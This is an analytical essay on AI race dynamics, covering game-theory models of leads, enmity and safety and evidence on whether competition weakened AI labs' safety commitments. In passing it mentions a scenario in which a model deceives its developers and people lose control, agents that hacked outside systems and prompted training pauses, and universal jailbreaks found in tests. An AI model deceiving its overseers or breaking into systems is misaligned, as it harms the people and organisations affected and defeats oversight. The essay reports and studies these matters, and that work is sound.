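Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat instead, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes unless

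s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that chose more safety than Δ/e would lose, and one that chose less would take extra risk for nothing. So the leader chooses exactly Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1, which is also the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. This is one reason to worry about how people talk about the race, since a politician who convinces a country that losing to China would be as bad as a catastrophe raises e.

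### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
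| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so with μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

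A more surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know how far along any team is, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a clear reason to cut corners.

That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, cutting corners is less worthwhile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of winning. If one of two equally capable countries pauses while the other races at a safety level of 0.85, the formula gives the racer an 82% chance when technological uncertainty is low (0.1) but only 57% when it is higher (0.5).

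Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the older model and recover Δ/e as the special case without luck. They find that when countries know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, and those that are close cut safety sharply. When luck matters enough, the first effect is larger and openness is safer than secrecy. In their main example, the two effects balance when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

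One historical argument for openness comes from the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind and rushed to build more. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

It is hard to say how much luck matters in AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to matter less when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most new language models are. If luck does matter less in AI, a precise public measurement showing that China is only weeks behind could be dangerous.

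### When a bigger lead does harm

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds cases where a bigger lead makes things worse, which never happens in the basic model. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it knows more. The state that is behind can also cause a disaster.

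A state that is slightly behind may gamble on technology it barely understands because it will probably lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the danger falls. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this holds only when the rivals are highly adversarial and the trailing state is fairly capable. A weaker or less hostile trailing state waits, and in that case catching up increases the danger.

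In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also reacted to their opponent's previous move. How people play a game is only weak evidence of how governments would act.

China has capable labs and is a few months behind, which is close to the dangerous case. Chip controls that widened the gap slightly could make a determined Chinese programme more reckless, while controls that widened it a lot might make the programme give up. But this matters less if China isn't trying to reach AGI first, and Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the danger.

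### When safety research does harm

Better safety knowledge can also increase the danger, because it makes a state more willing to deploy. In one example with enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version before fully mastering the technology if doing so carries a 21% chance of disaster. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both states use their most powerful version at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements then reduce the danger. Sharing safety research is therefore most useful when rivals would deploy anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high.

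Labs' response to a safety rule can also offset only part of its benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each devote half their computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the labs devote all the rest to capability, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%.

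The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't an estimate of the real danger. But the result is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks safety research is pointless in a race.

### A lead as a budget of time

A company that is four months ahead can, in principle, stop for four months to work on safety and still be level with its rival. Amodei's proposal for democracies relies on this, and the plot of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) depends on whether a company chooses to use its lead this way. In that scenario, an American company is a few months ahead of a Chinese one when its researchers find signs that their best model is deceiving them. In one ending, the company keeps going and people eventually lose control to AI. In the other, it stops using the model and builds more transparent ones, while the government gives it other American companies' computing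 power to protect its lead.

To apply Δ/e to a lead measured in months, you need to know how long full precautions would take. If they would take a year, a four-month lead is worth a Δ of 4/12, or 0.33. The leader can then afford the following safety levels:

| Time full precautions take | 4-month lead, e = 1 | 4-month lead, e = 0.5 | 8-month lead, e = 1 | 8-month lead, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
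| 6 months | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 24 months | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nobody knows which row is right, or whether any fixed amount of time would be enough. Whether the low or high estimate of China's lag is correct can therefore matter as much as whether a rival is bitter or moderate.

The table also overstates how safe any single American company can be, because its nearest rival may be only a month behind, as OpenAI was behind Anthropic in hacking. If precautions take a year, a company with a one-month lead can reach a safety level of only 0.08 at e = 1. American companies presumably mind losing to each other less than e = 1 implies, but even at e = 0.25 the figure is only 0.33.

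In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed all three labs by up to 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests a chance of about 66% for a four-month delay and 56% for an eight-month delay. These figures assume that every lab slows down; one lab slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less.

A leader can use a given lead to slow down only once, so it has a reason to save it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing think safety researchers need very capable models, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing down early mostly wastes time. In Gan's calibration of an 18-month period of fast progress, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. This supports racing now and stopping later, provided the leader does stop.

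### Will the leader spend it?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always uses its whole lead to improve safety, because a wider winning margin brings no benefit. But real companies can use a bigger lead to attract customers and investors. They also can't be sure how big the lead is while rivals keep their best models private. Stafford and colleagues add that a leader may rush to deploy because it thinks ending the race early is safer than letting a reckless follower cause a disaster.

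The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. By then the project had momentum and purposes other than beating Germany.

Getting ahead first and being careful later is a weak plan unless something forces the leader to stop, such as a law or a commitment that others can check. Racing also uses up some of the resources that a pause for safety work would need. Rendall and colleagues point out that it diverts people and money from safety research and leaves less time for it.

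### When would an agreement hold?

People who think racing is unavoidable usually see it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with an example in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They reject this model, partly because it leaves out how dangerous racing is.

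A small change to their example shows why that matters. Suppose any race carries a chance p of a disaster that is worth 0 to both sides. A lone racer then expects 4(1 − p), which is less than 3 if p is above 25%. In that case, neither side gains by starting a race, although each would still join one that the other had started. An agreement not to race can then hold without enforcement, as long as each side trusts or can see that the other is complying.

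Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a more realistic setting. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

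Suppose two AI firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 6% if they kept pace with safety research. Racing adds four points of growth, so both firms do better by slowing down if racing brings a risk of disaster above roughly 4% a year. They count only their own lost profits, and a firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at a lower risk.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's setting is probably the better guide to competition over several years, so governments should want to know about models that companies haven't released.

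A leader could also offer a follower something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its less advanced technology and the follower agrees not to pursue the most powerful kind. The paper compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Money works less well, because a follower that gets it all at once can keep racing, and a leader paying in instalments will stop once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to be a threat, so the leader has a reason to keep its side of the deal.

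When AGI is a very valuable prize and ordinary AI advances are also quite profitable, such a deal may need a gap between leader and follower that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear.

### Followers that publish their weights

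Open-weight developers make these deals much harder because there are several of them. If Washington persuaded Moonshot to hold back, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would still be close behind, and anyone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep improving it. A deal with the runner-up therefore increases Δ in the formula only to the leader's gap over the next team. If the leader shared technology with a company that publishes its work, companies that had made no promises would get it too.

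Beijing could negotiate for all the Chinese companies, and its draft export controls would give it a way to enforce an agreement. It couldn't negotiate for Mistral or for people who already have the weights of open models. Most of those people aren't racing, though. A bank that adapts Kimi for its own staff doesn't threaten OpenAI's lead. Far fewer have enough chips and skilled staff to overtake the leader, and those are the followers that matter.

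Adding even one serious competitor can greatly increase the share of computing power that labs put into capability research. In Gan's model, labs devote 11% of their computing power to it when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four, which is all they have left after safety work. As the number of labs grows, each one takes a smaller share of the total danger into account and has more rivals from which it can win the prize.

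But Gan also finds that complete openness would end the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. They would then slow down as much as under a common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and the leading American companies keep most of their findings private. At present, open-weight models shorten the lead those companies could use for safety work without ending the contest between them. These models may make first place less valuable, because customers can soon get something similar elsewhere, and in Gan's model labs also slow down when winning is worth less.

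### How realistic are the assumptions?

In the basic model, there is a single winner, and only the winner's precautions affect safety. If several companies build AGI at about the same time, each has less to lose by not being first, which should reduce the pressure to skip precautions. But then every company's mistakes affect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety falls when the loser's tests are dangerous too, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In their model, safety can fall by half when neither side knows its own capability.

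Most of the models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends this as a fair description of the United States and China but accepts that companies and smaller countries may be racing too.

Models of a race usually assume that everyone calculates the best response to everyone else, but people are less consistent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which an unsafe move takes a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one but increases the company's own risk of a setback. Language models played more extreme strategies than people did, but people varied more. Variation is a problem if any team can cause a disaster, because the most reckless team may matter more than the average one.

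The basic model's weakest assumption may be the fixed trade-off between safety and speed. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. An AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and hard to sell.

The formula can account for safety work that also improves the product. If half of all safety work improves the product enough to make up for the time it takes, precautions slow the leader half as much, so the same lead allows twice as much safety. A lead of 0.3 at e = 1 then allows safety of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If all safety work did this, there would be no trade-off between safety and speed, and racing would make AI safer.

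That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for tests of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. A model could fail those tests and still work very well for customers, so a company in a hurry can skip them without losing customers, at least until something goes wrong.

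## Has competition in fact lowered safety standards?

Competition has weakened some of the promises that leading AI companies made about safety. It is harder to tell whether competition has made their models less safe, because the same companies have held back models and paused training. Most of the pressure seems to come from other American companies, though Chinese competition has contributed at times.

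### What would count as evidence

If competition lowers safety standards, we would expect companies to loosen their safety rules and cite their rivals as the reason, test new models for less time, publish safety reports late or not at all, and release models with weaker safeguards. Any of these could have another cause. For example, a company might shorten its tests because it has automated them, or drop a rule because it never worked.

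Two changes that Anthropic made to its voluntary safety rules show the difficulty. In October 2024 it began reassessing its models after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that insider theft mattered little to the dangers in question. Eight days after that change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

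Anthropic didn't mention competitors in either case. The first explanation is convincing. The timing of the second change suggests that Anthropic was short of time, but that could have been for reasons other than competition.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. Testers were given six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

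Both explanations could be true. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's updated safety policy, published the same month, called for in-depth reviews as well as automated tests that could keep pace with rapid development. Automation saves time when a program can score the answers, but it helps much less when outside experts are looking for a weakness nobody has thought of, the kind of work that took two months with GPT-4.

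Safety reports have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a report and published one in August. Both companies were promoting their models as the best available, so they had a reason to hurry, but a company that didn't care much about safety reports would also have published them late.

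The record since then doesn't show a steady decline. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable 5's release. That is about half as long as for GPT-4 but still far longer than a few days, although companies also spend this time on work unrelated to safety.

### Clauses about competitors

In 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI has since published a separate document about its legal duties in California and Europe, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

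Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets staff consider how well other public models are protected when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if the security matches what other companies give comparable models.

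Anthropic has a rule of this kind too, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company | When competitors can affect the decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
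| Google | Other public models are as capable and have few safeguards | Also consider how well Google's own safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and past incidents |
| Anthropic | The industry's overall risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little it adds | Publish a comparison with competitors; if the argument plays a major role, get approval from the board and an independent trust |

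These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, and they make sense when people can already download an equally dangerous model.

The least careful developer can end up setting the standard. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks it was given. If Google built a model with the same hacking ability, its staff could count Kimi's lack of refusals as a reason to accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the less careful developer, but that promise is easy to keep when that developer's model refuses no hacking tasks. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk is a much more useful limit.

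OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause. Google makes no such promise in the passage about other companies' models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review by frontierrisk, found that Google still relies on its own judgement with "limited external accountability". It would therefore be harder for outsiders to tell whether competition had already influenced a decision at Google.

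### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest case of competition weakening a rule comes from Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the careful company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic announced a rewritten policy without that pledge (Anthropic, 2026). One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

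Anthropic argues in the current version, which took effect in July, that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. It therefore now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

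The two lists differ a lot for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic thinks anyone who builds such a model should make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require level four on the five-level security scale, which most AI companies probably haven't reached. At this stage, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and get an outside review, but it doesn't promise to hold back a model it can't protect from theft.

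Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to get one. It will then delay as long as needed to contain the risk, but only while it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker.

The first promise may already be relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. But with OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon have a similar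 model, so the promise probably doesn't bind it. The leader in the basic race model behaves the same way, using its lead for safety and stopping when the lead runs out.

In Anthropic's defence, it now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little risk beyond what competitors have already released. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Competition was one reason for the rewrite, but Anthropic had also found that fixed lists of protections for future models were too rigid.

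Even so, giving up the promise to pause was a real loss. Such a promise is most valuable when the company would lose a lot by pausing, and the new policy mostly leaves those situations to Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected.

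### Models and findings held back

Companies have also done things that a pure race would discourage. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave up two months of sales to the general public while OpenAI was catching up. (The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June is a different matter, because the government ordered it.)

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lose customers. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the government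 to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

These pauses followed incidents, but in November Anthropic delayed a model without one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for slowing AI development and disclosed that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

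*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about two-thirds of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed at its release. The delay shows that companies don't always put speed first.

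Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. This gives some support to what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which careful companies attract staff and customers and others have to copy them. But it is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in shares that had been on the market for less than two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing at the front, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to be careful. Mowshowitz adds that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

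Anthropic still does less on its own than it thinks all developers should do together. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The company calls this an experiment, so competition may not explain the whole difference, but a 90-day wait would be hard to sustain if OpenAI didn't wait too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across companies instead of depending on "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

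On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. Either company could have won a lot of attention by publishing first, so this is a good example of rivals cooperating on safety. It is weaker evidence that they would hold back a product, since they would then lose customers rather than prestige. Both companies also had a self-interested reason for secrecy, because publishing could have brought them serious trouble with the government.

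### Did holding models back make China look closer?

Restricting Mythos Preview made little difference to the measured gap by the time Kimi K3 came out. In figures compiled by scaling01, Mythos has an estimated 161 points on Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 has 160 and Kimi K3 has about 155.5. Excluding Mythos therefore reduces K3's gap in July from about 5.5 points to 4.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The lag in months doesn't change, because weaker American models had already passed K3's level before Mythos came out.

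Later delays could have had a much larger effect. Raschka matched K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.1, which scaling01 suspected Anthropic was already holding back in July. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on July 16, the day K3 came out, instead of September 1, K3.1 Pro would have been 111 days behind rather than 64. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a release that early was possible or would have been safe.

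A pause in training, by contrast, slows the American company itself. The six-week delay should narrow the real gap as well as the visible one, unless Chinese labs depend so heavily on copying American models that they slow down too.

### Chinese labs by the same tests

Most Chinese labs do worse than the leading American ones on these tests. The nonprofit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

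American safeguards have many weaknesses. The nonprofit Far.ai tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals on nearly any subject. But someone has to find those prompts first, and the company can then block them.

Chinese companies have also published less about how they manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version that predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind, and the others are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Its closest equivalent is the framework for open-weight models that it wrote with Concordia AI, which recommends stricter limits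 than GLM-5.2 seems to have had.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), also signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which include testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Two months later, a Chinese standards body updated the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and help with weapons. But these documents are voluntary or advisory, and the results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 suggest that signing one doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

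A company's nationality isn't a reliable guide to its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. China's Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. The institute had warned in an earlier edition that its criteria reward companies for publishing their own rules, which is less customary in China, where the government regulates more of what companies do.

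Several things could explain the weaker Chinese results:

- **Rules.** Stanford's Graham Webster told TechCrunch that China's AI rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse. A lab with a small compliance team will work on what regulators check. California and the European Union, meanwhile, now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so American companies can't take all the credit for having them.
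- **Resources.** Z.ai has far less money and computing power than OpenAI. That could explain thin testing, but training a model to refuse obvious requests for attack code is fairly cheap. Meta and xAI have plenty of money and still got a D.
- **Open release.** A lab has less reason to train refusals if users can strip them out. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and tested a deliberately altered version before publishing the weights, so open release doesn't force a lab to skip this work.
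- **Racing.** Chinese labs compete fiercely with one another, and scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month of the American labs' time. But Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of its hacking ability, and Moonshot removed some hacking data from K3.1 Pro, so Chinese labs do sometimes accept delays or weaker results.

Different rules probably best explain the missing refusals, and a shortage of money and staff probably best explains the thin testing. Racing may well make both worse. A comparison with ByteDance's closed models would help, since ByteDance faces the same rules as Z.ai but is rich and doesn't publish its main weights. If its models also refused almost nothing, neither a lack of money nor open release could be the main cause of the missing refusals.

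### China or American rivals?

When companies explain why they can't slow down alone, they mostly cite competitors in general or other American companies. The Financial Times named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to keep up with. Amodei compared his six-week delay with the gaps between American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

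People more often cite China as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he doesn't think China prevents American companies from taking reasonable precautions. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow them and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

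Anthropic has also used safety as an argument for keeping China further behind. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), it warned in May 2026 that if American and Chinese labs were nearly tied, both would spend less time on testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, but it was a prediction, and Anthropic made it while arguing that democracies should protect their lead in computing power.

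The timing of releases also suggests that American rivals matter more than Chinese ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then came out within six weeks of one another, all before Kimi K3. After K3, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, and Fable 5.1 didn't come out until September. If Chinese competition were the main pressure, K3 should have made them release models faster.

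The best evidence of Chinese pressure is Sam Altman's response to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. He wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The shortened tests that the Financial Times described and OpenAI's clause about competitors both came less than three months later. R1 may have contributed to both, although OpenAI was also competing with Google and xAI at the time.

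An agreement among American companies could therefore relieve much of the pressure even if China didn't join. The companies disagree about how to reach one. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several labs in several countries, each able to check on the others, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote the same week that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Rules that cover only American companies would stop them from undercutting one another on safety, but wouldn't affect a Chinese open-weight model with no safeguards, which could still count as a reason to relax safety standards under Google's policy.
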